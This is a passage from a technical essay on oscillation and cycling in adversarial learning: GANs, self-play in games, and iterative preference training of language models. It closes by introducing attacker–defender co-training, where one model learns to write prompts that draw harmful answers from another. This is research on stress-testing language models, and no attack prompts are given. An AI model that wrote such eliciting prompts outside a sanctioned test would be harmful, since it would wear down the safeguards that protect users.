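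Chaos needn't lower the players' average payoffs. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* points out that in the zero-sum game of Sato and colleagues, play stays at a constant Kullback–Leibler divergence from equilibrium, and both players earn the value of the game on average over time. In versions that aren't zero-sum, Sato and colleagues found chaotic transients, where play is irregular for a while but eventually settles. Sanders and colleagues calculate that in random games with many moves, the range of learning settings that lead to a stable fixed point shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

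These results don't prove that GANs cycle. The recurrence theorem covers learning in continuous time, where players adjust probabilities over a finite list of moves and payoffs are linear in each player's probabilities. A network's loss is not linear in its parameters, and GAN training takes finite steps.

### The simplest GAN

A GAN's generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives an image, either from the training data or from the generator, and outputs a probability D that it is real. In the original version, the discriminator tries to raise the following quantity and the generator tries to lower it:

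average of log D(real image) + average of log(1 − D(generated image))

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p/(p + q) for each image, where p and q are the image's probability densities under the data and the generator. If the discriminator were always at this optimum, the generator would descend a fixed loss and, by the potential-function argument, could not cycle. But Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) explain in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* that recomputing the optimum after every generator step isn't feasible. Instead, the networks take turns, and each one trains against an opponent that keeps changing.

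In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) reduce GAN training to two numbers, θ and ψ. In their *Dirac-GAN*, every real data point is 0 and the generator always outputs θ. The discriminator gives a number x the score ψx, and here a high score means "fake". The generator adjusts θ to lower f(ψθ) and the discriminator adjusts ψ to raise it, where f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)).

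Suppose θ starts at 1 and ψ at 0. The fake data lie to the right of the real data, so the discriminator increases its slope ψ, which pushes the generator left. When θ reaches 0, the fake data match the real data, but the slope is at its steepest and pushes θ past 0. The discriminator then reverses its slope, but by the time it has done so, θ is far to the left.

The generator and discriminator do not settle at the solution. When both real and generated points are 0, the discriminator's score is 0 whatever its slope ψ, so no gradient pushes the slope toward 0. In continuous time, θ² + ψ² stays constant. The eigenvalues at the fixed point are ±i/2, so near the origin the dynamics are those of the xy game at half speed. Giving the discriminator several steps per generator step makes the pair rotate faster but does not draw them toward the solution.

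Many GANs use the *non-saturating loss* instead, in which the generator raises log D(generated image). This gives it a stronger gradient when the discriminator easily spots its images. Mescheder and colleagues found that with this loss the continuous Dirac-GAN does converge, though extremely slowly. Averaged over a lap, the distance r from the fixed point follows

1/r² = 1/r₀² + t/8

A run at distance 0.1 takes about 190 laps to reach 0.05, and the next halving takes four times as long. The eigenvalues are ±i/2 with this loss too, so when the real parts are zero, we can't use the eigenvalues to tell an endless cycle from a slow spiral.

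With simultaneous steps of finite size h, the outward push of the steps balances the weak inward pull on a loop of radius about √(2h). Runs that start inside or outside the loop approach it, so it is a true limit cycle. Its radius is about 0.45 at h = 0.1, and reducing the step size by a factor of 100 shrinks it only by a factor of 10.

Researchers disagree about how closely the Dirac-GAN resembles a real GAN. Qin and colleagues consider purely rotating games irrelevant to neural-network GANs. They point out that the discriminator's loss on real data doesn't depend on the generator, and argue that it therefore adds a term that breaks the pure rotation. In the Dirac-GAN this term is constant, because the score at 0 never changes. Mescheder and colleagues argue that something similar happens whenever the data lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible images, as natural images may.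 The discriminator can then change its slope across the surface without changing its scores on real data. Even if the data spread slightly around the surface, the eigenvalues lie very close to the imaginary axis.

Experiments haven't settled the dispute. Qin and colleagues trained GANs on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet with more accurate step rules and got competitive images, but they also added a regulariser to control the size of the gradients. On a small mixture of Gaussians, even plain steps worked with the regulariser, and the gradients grew large without it. So the good results can't be credited to more accurate steps alone.

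### Mode hopping, mode collapse and forgetting

Metz and colleagues demonstrated GAN cycles with a simple dataset of points in a plane, drawn from eight Gaussian clusters, or *modes*, arranged in a ring. The generator of their standard GAN put nearly all its output on one cluster at a time and moved from cluster to cluster during training.

For a fixed discriminator, the generator's best response is to produce only the point that the discriminator scores as most real. The discriminator then lowers its score for that point, so another cluster scores higher and the generator moves there. This resembles best-response play in rock-paper-scissors, except that the generator moves only gradually towards its best response. When Metz and colleagues made the generator's updates account for the discriminator's next ten updates, the generator's output spread over all eight clusters and stayed there.

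The same thing happened with MNIST images of handwritten digits. Metz and colleagues paired a convolutional discriminator with a recurrent generator, which drew each digit one column of pixels at a time. Without the lookahead, the generator cycled through digit-like blobs.

Mode hopping is easy to confuse with *mode collapse*, in which the generator produces one image, or a few very similar ones, and stays there, because a single checkpoint looks the same in both cases. In another test, Metz and colleagues built a dataset with 1,000 modes, one for each combination of three digits. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, a standard GAN covered about 31 of them. Whether a later checkpoint would cover the same 31 can't be determined from this count. It can be determined by comparing generated images from several checkpoints, since the set of modes changes only with hopping.

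A separate problem is that the discriminator can forget old samples. The standard loss uses only real images and the generator's current output. If the generator stops producing a certain kind of unrealistic image, the loss no longer constrains the discriminator's scores for such images, so the discriminator may start to accept them as real. One can test for this by saving old generated images and scoring them with the current discriminator.

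The result should be interpreted carefully if the old images look like real data. Once the generator leaves a cluster in the ring of Gaussians, only real points remain there, so even a perfect discriminator should score points in that cluster as real. The generator can then lower its loss by returning, so hopping can occur even if the discriminator forgets nothing. Forgetting could add to the hopping by making the discriminator score discarded, unrealistic images as real too.

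### Looking for rotation in trained GANs

By 2019 the theory of rotation was based mostly on toy examples. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) introduced a measurement called the *path-angle* to check whether rotation also occurs in GANs trained on real images.

The path-angle is measured along the straight line from the parameters of both networks at the start of training, ω, to their parameters near the end, ω′. A point on the line is (1 − α)ω + αω′, so α = 0 gives ω, α = 1 gives ω′, and larger values of α give points beyond ω′. At each point, the path-angle is the cosine of the angle between the direction of the line and the direction in which training would move the parameters from there.

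If the fixed point only attracts, the cosine is close to 1 before the end point and switches abruptly to −1 just past it. If the motion only rotates, the cosine is near 0 along most of the line, because circular motion is perpendicular to any line through the circle's centre. But a real end point always misses the fixed point slightly, so the cosine rises or falls sharply where the line passes closest to the fixed point, because the circular motion there is parallel to the line.

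This "bump" near α = 1 indicates rotation. In two dimensions its height is δ/√(δ² + s²), where δ is the shortest distance from the line to the fixed point and s is the distance along the line from the point closest to it. With both attraction and rotation, the plot shows a bump and a change of sign. In a large network, only part of the rotation lies along the line, so the bump's height stays well below 1.

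Berard and colleagues trained GANs on three datasets, using either the non-saturating loss or WGAN-GP. In WGAN-GP, the discriminator outputs an unbounded score and a penalty controls its slope.

| Dataset | Networks | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 numbers from a mixture of two Gaussians | One hidden layer of 100 units each | 30,000 steps on the full dataset |
| MNIST | DCGAN, a standard convolutional design | 100,000 or 200,000 steps on batches |
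| CIFAR10 | ResNet, a deeper convolutional design | Steps on batches |

On the Gaussian mixture, they used extragradient, which updates the parameters using the gradient from one step ahead, because ordinary gradient descent was unstable and didn't seem to converge. For the image datasets, they mainly reported results from ExtraAdam, which combines extragradient with the Adam optimiser. Each line ran from the random starting parameters to the best-performing parameters in that run. They repeated the measurement with several nearby end points to reduce the effect of noise.

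The bump appeared in every combination of loss and dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR10 it appeared with a sign change, which indicates both rotation and attraction. One run on the Gaussian mixture showed a clear bump but no sign change, as nearly pure rotation would produce.

The eigenvalues of the Jacobian were consistent with this, as many had large imaginary parts. They clustered near the imaginary axis with the non-saturating loss and spread further to the right with WGAN-GP, which indicates stronger attraction. Berard and colleagues suggest that this may explain why WGAN-GP performed slightly better.

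Training can rotate around an end point without cycling forever. At most end points, the eigenvalues had positive real parts, which together with large imaginary parts describe a decaying spiral. In a few cases, including a CIFAR10 run with Adam, some eigenvalues had negative real parts, so those end points were unstable. Berard and colleagues report that one unstable end point performed about as well as the stable ones. They computed only the largest eigenvalues, so they could have missed a weak instability.

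They also tested whether the end points were local Nash equilibria, by checking whether a small change to either network could lower its loss while the other network stayed fixed. None were, because the generator was always at a saddle point, where some small changes would lower its loss. With the non-saturating loss on CIFAR10, the discriminator was at a saddle point too. The GANs still generated good images, as measured by the Inception score, which rewards recognisable, varied images.

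A point can be stable without being an equilibrium because the other network reacts. For example, suppose the first player adjusts x to lower ½x² − ½xy, and the second adjusts y to lower −¼y² + 2xy. These losses give the same Jacobian as an example by Berard and colleagues. If x stayed at 0, the second player could lower its loss by moving y away from 0 in either direction. But when y becomes positive, the first player moves x towards y/2, and once x is larger than y/4, the second player's gradient pushes y back. The Jacobian's eigenvalues are 0.25 ± 0.66i, so the pair spirals in to the origin.

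Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, prove that such points also exist in zero-sum games. They also show that some games have Nash equilibria that gradient training avoids from almost every starting point. So a run may settle with a duality gap well above zero, and a large gap alone doesn't show that the run is cycling.

### Where adversarial losses survive

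Diffusion models have replaced GANs in much of image generation, but developers still use adversarial losses to make diffusion models faster. A diffusion model builds an image by removing noise over many steps. In *distillation*, developers train a copy to do this in one or a few steps, often with a discriminator that compares the copy's output with real images.

Papers in this area often report instability. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) reports that applying adversarial training directly to a diffusion model led to collapse, so a simpler form of distillation had to come first. *Phased One-Step Adversarial Equilibrium for Video Diffusion Models* (2025) and *AAD-1* (2026) also use a preparatory phase. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), which describes a family of image and video models, reports that adversarial training of its fast "Flash" video models was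 much more stable when noise was added to the images before passing them to the discriminator.

The clearest recent account of swings is in *ROAD*, where Li, You and Huang (2026) distilled large text-to-image models with a single adversarial objective. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. In an early version, FID improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly got worse.

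Their discriminator takes as input a random mixture of each image's features, drawn once and kept for the whole run. They suspected that the generator and discriminator had adapted to this one mixture. To check, they swapped new random mixtures into checkpoints from between 5,000 and 30,000 steps. The gap between the discriminator's scores for real and generated images fell from about 5 to about 0. Drawing a new mixture every 5,000 steps prevented the late decline.

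This looks more like a mutual dependence between the two networks than a cycle. With the fixed mixture, the gap in scores stayed nearly constant while the images got worse, whereas in the Dirac-GAN the discriminator's slope keeps reversing. But one summary number can hide a rotation among millions of parameters, and Li and colleagues didn't test for one. Their "Jacobian R1" penalty concerns how the discriminator's scores change with the input image, so it is unrelated to the Jacobian of the game.

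The game Jacobian appears in recent theory. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) uses it to analyse local convergence. *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (2026) uses it to derive stability conditions for a simplified GAN. There is little recent evidence from trained networks. Foglia and colleagues include a spectral analysis in their work on GANs for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. There appears to be no published measurement of rotation in the large image and video models that now use adversarial losses, so it is unknown whether their instability has the same cause as the Dirac-GAN's.

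## Self-play and the return of old strategies

The two networks in a GAN do different jobs, whereas in *self-play* one program plays both sides of a game and learns by competing against copies or earlier versions of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists Go, chess, poker and video games among the areas where self-play has produced strategies beyond human expertise.

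The simplest form, naive self-play, repeats three steps:

1. Copy the current player and freeze the copy.
2. Train the player until it beats the copy.
3. Discard the copy and return to step 1 with the improved player.

Self-play has an advantage over training against one fixed opponent because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. Once a player wins almost every game, small changes to it barely affect the results, so the gradient nearly vanishes.

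Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play relies on a hidden assumption that a player who beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. This is true if each player has a single level of strength and the stronger player tends to win, but not in rock-paper-scissors, where each version beats the one before and the fourth is the same as the first.

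### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues use a continuous relative of rock-paper-scissors, the *disc game*, to show how this happens when a player changes gradually. The game is zero-sum, and each player is a point in a disc centred on the origin. When v = (v₁, v₂) plays w = (w₁, w₂), the payoff to v is

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

In a disc of radius √2 or more, these three players form a ring:

1. (1, 0) beats (0, 1), because 1·1 − 0·0 = 1.
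2. (0, 1) beats (−1, −1), because 0·(−1) − 1·(−1) = 1.
3. (−1, −1) beats (1, 0), because (−1)·0 − (−1)·1 = 1.

In general, a player beats everyone less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to everyone less than half a turn clockwise. The best response to any opponent away from the centre is on the edge of the disc, a quarter turn clockwise from that opponent. If a player starts on the edge and repeatedly switches to the best response to its current version, its fifth version is identical to its first.

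As in the xy example, gradient steps move the player in a circle, here clockwise, and gradually push it outwards until it reaches the edge. A player at distance r from the centre of a disc of radius R has an exploitability of rR, so training makes it steadily easier to exploit, even though it always draws against its own copy. A player at the centre draws against everyone and can't be exploited, but self-play never reaches the centre from any other starting point.

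A short run would not reveal the cycle. During the first half turn, each version beats all the earlier ones, so the results look like a perfect ranking. The latest version starts losing to the first only after that. Balduzzi and colleagues also note that, in games generally, a player who seems outclassed may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed.

### Splitting a win-rate table into a ranking and a cycle

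Most games mix skill with cycles. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to separate the two in a table of results. One example has three Go programs: a version of AlphaGo with a value network, which estimates who is winning; a version with a policy network, which suggests moves; and an older program called Zen. The value version beat the policy version in 70 percent of games, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60 percent of games.

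To split the table, subtract ½ from each win rate so that an even match counts as 0. Each program's rating is its average result, counting a 0 for playing itself:

- policy: (−0.2 + 0.5)/3 = 0.10
- value: (0.2 − 0.1)/3 = 0.03
- Zen: (−0.5 + 0.1)/3 = −0.13

The *transitive part* of a result is the difference between the two ratings. The *cyclic part* is whatever remains.

| Pairing | Win rate of the first program | Win rate minus ½ | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
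|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value against policy | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.07 | 0.27 |
| Policy against Zen | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Zen against value | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.17 | 0.27 |

With three players, the cyclic part always gives each player the same advantage over the next player in the cycle. Here it accounts for 71 percent of the sum of squares of the adjusted results. The ratings alone predict the wrong winner in two of the three pairings, and so do Elo ratings, the standard system in chess.

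A cyclic part doesn't prove that a ring exists. Suppose player 1 wins 60 percent of games against each of players 2 and 3, and player 2 wins 90 percent against player 3. There is no ring, but the split gives a cyclic part of 0.13 and gives the highest rating to player 2, who usually loses to player 1. This happens because the method treats any result that isn't a simple difference in ratings as cyclic. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, argue that many real games are like this. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) gives an example with no rings that a related method breaks down into cyclic parts only. Showing that a ring exists requires finding players who beat one another in a circle, over enough games to rule out luck.

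### Robots that rediscovered the same strategies

Researchers saw strategies return in evolved robots long before the recent work on neural networks. Nolfi and Floreano (1998), in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, evolved the controllers of two small wheeled robots in a square arena 47 centimetres wide. The predator had a camera. The prey could move twice as fast but could only sense objects within 3 or 4 centimetres. The predator won if it touched the prey within the time limit; otherwise the prey won.

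Each population had 100 robots and evolved for 100 generations. In every generation, the best 20 robots each produced five slightly mutated offspring. This isn't strictly self-play, because predator and prey are different, but each side still trains only against recent opponents.

In all ten runs, the predator and the prey each kept returning to the same two kinds of strategy. Nolfi and Floreano call the predator's A1 and A2 and the prey's B1 and B2.

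| Stage | Predator | Prey | Who has the advantage | What changes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1B1 | Chases | Keeps still, often near a wall | Predator | Prey starts moving fast |
| A1B2 | Chases | Moves fast | Prey | Predator stops chasing and waits |
| A2B2 | Waits for the prey to come close | Moves fast | Predator | Prey goes back to keeping still |
| A2B1 | Waits for the prey to come close | Keeps still | Prey | Predator goes back to chasing |

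The pattern then starts again at A1B1. It has the same structure as matching pennies.

In Nolfi and Floreano's best run, the prey adopted strategy B2 in generation 21, dropped it 15 generations later, and returned to it in generations 58 and 98. The predator discovered strategy A2 in generation 10, dropped it 28 generations later, and rediscovered it in generation 57. When Nolfi and Floreano tested the best robots against opponents from every generation, later robots did no better on average than earlier ones.

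Testing each robot against the best opponents from the previous ten generations was meant to stabilise training. But a strategy could last more than ten generations, so the one it had replaced could disappear from the tests.

The table simplifies the pattern. The predators' behaviour covered a continuous range between A1 and A2, and some prey evolved a hybrid strategy of waiting until they sensed the predator and then moving fast. In a shorter account, *How Co-Evolution can Enhance the Adaptive Power of Artificial Evolution*, Nolfi and Floreano suggest why the hybrid didn't last. It worked fairly well against both kinds of predator, but a specialised strategy may have worked better against whichever kind was common at the time, so selection could discard the more general one. These results come from simulations, but the same basic experiment on real robots showed no significant difference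 in dynamics.

### Comparing forms of self-play

Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, 2020) looked for cycles in neural networks that played ten-round matches of rock-paper-scissors. The networks could remember the last three rounds, and the player with the higher total score won the match. All the networks learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that makes rewarded actions more likely in small steps.

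The training runs used different methods for choosing opponents. For each method, Hernandez and colleagues saved 100 checkpoints over 12,800 matches, then estimated the checkpoints' win rates against one another from 30 matches between each pair.

| Opponents during training | Result |
|---|---|
| Latest version only (naive self-play) | Each checkpoint beat the one before, but results against older ones alternated between winning and losing |
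| Random versions from the later half of training so far | Checkpoints tended to beat that half but lost to versions just outside it |
| Random versions from all of training so far | Checkpoints beat most earlier ones |
| Versions from all of training so far, with extra weight on recent ones | Cycles similar to those of naive self-play |
| An equilibrium mix of saved versions | Some improvement, but checkpoints after the 37th lost to those from the 20th to the 26th |

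These results come from one run per method, although Hernandez and colleagues describe them as representative of many runs. With 30 matches, a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so single entries in the win-rate tables are weak evidence. The evidence for cycling under naive self-play is more convincing because the cycling appeared across almost all checkpoints.

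Hernandez and colleagues also compared whole sets of checkpoints and let each set use its best mix. Surprisingly, the set from naive self-play matched or beat those from the other methods. They suggest this is probably because naive self-play quickly passed through rock, paper and scissors, and a mix of those three is enough to play well. As with the time average in fictitious play, the mix can be good even when every checkpoint in it is easy to beat.

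### The spinning-top hypothesis

Self-play works in chess and Go even though cycles are easy to produce. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers a possible explanation, proposing that cycles are common among players of middling skill and rare among the very strong and the very weak. If height represents skill and width represents the extent of cycling, the game is shaped like a spinning top. Middling players can have many styles that counter one another, but results among the strongest players depend more on skill than on style.

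To test this, they sampled about 1,000 players for each of several games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. Most of the players used tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves, and they differed in search depth and random seed. Some tried to lose, so that the sample would include very weak play. For StarCraft II, they used players from AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program.

They then sorted the players into *Nash clusters*. They computed an equilibrium of the win-rate table, put the players it uses into the first cluster, removed them, and repeated this with the rest. A cluster's place in the order measures skill, and its size measures cycling. Rock, paper and scissors would form one cluster of three, while a strict ranking would put each player in a cluster of its own. In all nine real games they studied, the largest clusters were in the middle of the order.

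Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that Go contains cycles of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In these cycles, each player uses its early moves to signal which strategy it is following, and both then play to produce the winner listed in a prearranged table. Such strategies are weak and artificial, so the proof doesn't show that training would encounter them.

Human games show a similar shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in games from two online chess servers, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Both also counted how many rings of three each player belonged to. That count would taper off for the strongest and weakest players in any game, because each player in a ring beats one of the other two and loses to the other. With n opponents, a player who beats half of them can belong to at most 0.25n² rings, while one who beats 90 percent can belong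 to at most 0.09n². The Nash clusters are better evidence because they don't depend on this count.

The hypothesis predicts few cycles among very strong players. A program that starts near the top, perhaps because it searches ahead or has learned from human games, might therefore improve steadily through naive self-play. But some variety remained even among the strongest players of 3×3 Go. The measurements also cover only the sampled players, and a strong player can still lose to an unusual opponent, as exploits against top Go programs have shown.

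### Recent measurements with language models

Cycling and progress can also occur together. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. Each round evolved a new champion to beat those of the last K rounds. With K = 1, this is close to naive self-play.

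Raising K from 1 to 10 reduced the number of rings of three by 77 percent. Yet at every value of K, later champions tended to be stronger against human-written programs they hadn't faced during evolution. Even the runs with the most rings were improving, so finding rings among checkpoints doesn't mean that progress has stopped.

In *Who is a Better Player*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran tournaments among 20 existing language-model players, with no training between games. They drew an arrow from the winner to the loser of each game and counted the closed loops. Tournaments averaged 93 loops in Gomoku (five in a row), 79 each in Reversi and tic-tac-toe, and 8 in chess.

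These loops are weak evidence of real intransitivity, because each pair of players met only once per tournament. If 20 players decided every game by tossing a coin, their results would contain 285 three-player loops on average. The low count for chess may not mean much either, because draws can't be part of a loop and so make loops less likely.

### Which games make cycling likely

Simultaneous moves and hidden information make cycling more likely. In rock-paper-scissors or poker, a predictable player is easy to exploit, so good play usually involves randomness. Most predictable strategies have a counter, which has its own counter. In chess and Go, players take turns and can see the whole board, so they can play optimally without randomness. Weaker players can still form rings, as the three Go programs did.

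A large supply of counter-strategies also encourages cycling. In Colonel Blotto, two players split their troops among several battlefields, and the player with more troops on a battlefield wins it. A split that beats one opponent often loses badly to another. In Blotto and a continuous version of it, Balduzzi and colleagues found that training against mixes of earlier players worked much better than self-play. Czarnecki and colleagues found that Blotto's clusters keep growing as skill increases, so the game doesn't have the spinning-top shape.

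A game isn't cyclic just because it is zero-sum or complicated. If Elo ratings fully describe a zero-sum game, it has no cycles and naive self-play works. Go is far more complicated than rock-paper-scissors, but self-play has been much more successful in Go.

Even hidden information may be less of an obstacle than researchers once thought. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) carried out more than 7,000 training runs and computed exploitability exactly in five large games. Researchers had developed methods based on fictitious play and other game-theoretic ideas because naive self-play seemed to fail, but these methods did no better than general-purpose ones such as PPO.

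This doesn't fully vindicate naive self-play, because the PPO method of Rudolph and colleagues also pulls the player towards choosing actions uniformly at random, according to *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026). This pull can act like the damping term in the xy example. The choice of learning method also matters. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces VRPO, whose exploitability was more than 15 percent lower than that of PPO and other policy-gradient methods. However, high exploitability alone isn't evidence of cycling.

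Cycling also depends on what the players can do. When Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a camera with a 240-degree view, the prey could get better at the strategy they already had, and both predator and prey kept improving for many generations. Without the camera, the prey often couldn't see the predator coming, so they had little room to refine a strategy, and switching to another was the easiest way to escape.

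## Language models trained on their own output or against an adapting opponent

A language model's training environment can react to it even without an opponent. In *preference training*, the model writes several answers to a prompt, people or another model judge which are better, and developers train the model to give the preferred answers more often. In the iterative version, they repeat this with the updated model, so the answers compared in each later round depend on the earlier training.

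Any rock-paper-scissors pattern is now in the judges' preferences. Suppose a third of the judges rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Every judge is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the model mostly gives A, the comparisons favour C, so training moves the model towards C. Once it mostly gives C, the comparisons favour B, and once it mostly gives B, they favour A again.

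### What one round does

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, work out when this loop settles. They use Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a training method that rewards the model for answers likely to win comparisons and penalises it for moving away from a *reference model*. For one prompt with a fixed list of possible answers, the best solution to a round has a simple form:

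new probability of an answer ∝ reference probability × exp(β · win rate)

The win rate is how often judges prefer the answer to the ones it is compared with. Four numbers then control the dynamics:

- α is how far the reference model follows the current one. At α = 0 the reference is always the same base model, and at α = 1 it is the latest model.
- λ is the share of comparison answers drawn from the current model. The rest come from a fixed source.
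- β is the strength of the update. Many other papers use β for the strength of the pull towards the reference, which is the inverse.
- a is the margin of the preference cycle. Each of three answers beats the next with probability ½ + a, so the judges above give a = 1/6.

If the base model and the fixed source both give each answer a probability of 1/3, that even mix is a fixed point. Near it, each round multiplies the model's deviation from the even mix by the complex number α ± iaβλ/√3. The real part is what the reference carries over from the last round, and the imaginary part is the turn that the cyclic preferences add. The deviation grows if this number has an absolute value above 1, so the even mix is unstable when

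α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1

With α = 1, this holds for every positive β, λ and a. If λ is also 1, the update is exactly multiplicative weights played against a copy of itself, and the swings grow as they did in Garrido-Merchán's simulation. With α below 1, the pull towards the base model keeps the swings bounded but doesn't always stop them.

### A run that converges and looks like a cycle

With α = 0.5, a = 0.3 and λ = 1, each answer beats the next 80 percent of the time and all comparisons come from the current model. The condition becomes 0.25 + 0.03β² > 1, so the threshold is β = 5. At that threshold, the multiplier is 0.5 ± 0.87i, which rotates the deviation by 60 degrees per round, so a full cycle takes six rounds.

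At β = 4.9 the run converges. The table shows one lap from a slightly uneven start, with probabilities rounded to the nearest percent.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 36 | 27 | 36 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 27 | 36 | 36 |
| 4 | 30 | 39 | 30 |
| 5 | 36 | 36 | 28 |
| 6 | 39 | 31 | 30 |

The lead passes from A to C to B and back to A, and the swing is barely smaller than before. Close to the even mix, the swing takes about 46 rounds to halve. At β = 5.1, a small swing instead takes about 46 rounds to double. A team that ran ten rounds would see the lead go around more than one and a half times in either case, and would probably call both runs cycles.

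Chen and colleagues also prove that a much stricter condition guarantees convergence from any starting point and for any preferences, cyclic or not. In this example, it holds only for β below about 1.9. Runs that start near the even mix still converge for β between 1.9 and 5, but the theorem doesn't cover them. The condition is this strict because the proof covers the worst case. It adds the carry-over and the turn as if they pushed in the same direction, although they are at right angles near the even mix. It also assumes that the probabilities react to each update as strongly as they can, which is one and a half times as strongly as at the even mix.

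Both limits fall as the reference follows the model more closely. These are the values for a = 0.3 and λ = 1:

| α | Convergence guaranteed for β below | Even mix unstable for β above | Rounds per lap at the instability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.85 | 5.77 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.92 | 5.00 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 2.52 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 44 |

The laps also get longer. Near the threshold at α = 0.9, a ten-round project would stop before completing the first lap, so its results would look like steady movement in one direction. One anchoring remedy, drawing half of the comparison answers from a fixed source, doubles every β in the table.

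A margin of 0.3 is fairly high. A judge with a consistent ranking can hold at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so among consistent judges the three probabilities add up to at most 2, and the margin can be at most 1/6. With α = 0.5 and λ = 1, lowering the margin from 0.3 to 1/6 raises the threshold from 5 to 9. Margins above 1/6 require judges who are individually inconsistent, perhaps because they focus on accuracy in one comparison and tone in another.

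Chen and colleagues reach the same qualitative conclusions for direct preference optimization (DPO), a more widely known method. DPO assumes that every answer has a single score, but training can still cycle when the preferences are cyclic, because the fitted scores depend on which answers the judges compared, and those answers change from round to round.

### Preference tables made from real ratings

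To test the theory, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset of language-model answers that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took 7,497 prompts with four answers each and made a table of win probabilities for each prompt. They kept only the 118 tables that contained a cycle and the 4,924 that were *strongly transitive*, meaning that the answers form a ranking in which an answer's advantage never shrinks as the gap in rank widens.

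They then applied the update formula to each table for 3,000 rounds. On the cyclic tables, the swings grew on average as α or the product βλ increased. The results varied a lot between tables, as the theory predicts, since the threshold depends on the preferences.

All 118 cycles exist only because the tables compare different pairs of answers on different qualities. For each pair, Chen and colleagues picked one of the five qualities at random and turned the difference in ratings into a win probability. A table based on a single quality can't contain a cycle, because the ratings for that quality put the answers in order.

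The method also produces stronger cycles than a crowd of consistent judges could. In the cyclic table printed in the paper, three answers each beat the next with probability 0.73. These probabilities add up to 2.19, but consistent judges could reach at most 2. The experiment therefore supports the claim that cyclic preferences can make iterative training oscillate, but it can't show how often people's preferences are cyclic. Fewer than 2 percent of the tables had a cycle, even though the method favours cycles.

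These experiments did not involve training a language model. The formula assumes that each round finds the exact optimum for a few answers to one prompt. In a real model, training on one prompt changes the answers to others, and developers usually stop each round well before any optimum. The thresholds above are a guide to what makes cycling more likely, but I would not use them to predict when a particular project will start to cycle.

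If someone else's training curve is an average over several runs, it can look smooth even when every run is cycling. Chen and colleagues replaced each win probability with the result of five simulated comparisons, kept that noisy table fixed for the run, and repeated this 50 times. When the oscillations were strong, their timing differed so much between repeats that averaging the curves cancelled them out.

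### Collapse onto one answer

Without a preference cycle, the same loop can end with the model giving a single answer almost every time. If there are only two answers and judges prefer the first 80 percent of the time, the first answer's win rate is always 0.3 higher than the second's, whatever mix of answers supplies the comparisons. Each round therefore adds 0.3β to the log odds of the first answer over the second, in addition to whatever carries over from the reference.

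With β = 5 and an even base model, the results depend strongly on α:

- At α = 0, the first answer settles at 82 percent, close to the share of judges who prefer it.
- At α = 0.5, it settles at 95 percent.
- At α = 0.9, the second answer's share falls to about one in three million.
- At α = 1, the odds keep growing without limit.

Chen and colleagues prove a general version for strongly transitive preferences. Apart from ties, training with α = 1 always ends in complete collapse. For lower α, the model gets arbitrarily close to complete collapse as βλ/(1 − α) grows. In the HelpSteer experiment, raising α or βλ brought the final model's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, close to zero.

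They also list heavier sampling from the current model as a cause of collapse, but their results are less clear here. When they varied λ separately from β, a higher λ gave slightly higher entropy. In the two-answer example, λ has no effect.

Collapse is a form of convergence, but at a single checkpoint it can look the same as a cycle, because a model partway through a large swing can also have very low entropy. Comparing several checkpoints tells them apart, as it does with mode collapse and mode hopping in GANs.

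### Training an attacker and a defender together

Some developers train a language model against an opponent. An *attacker* model learns to write prompts that elicit harmful answers, and a *defender* learns to answer safely. The pair resembles Nolfi and Floreano's predator and prey, so old tactics might come back once the defender stops training against them.

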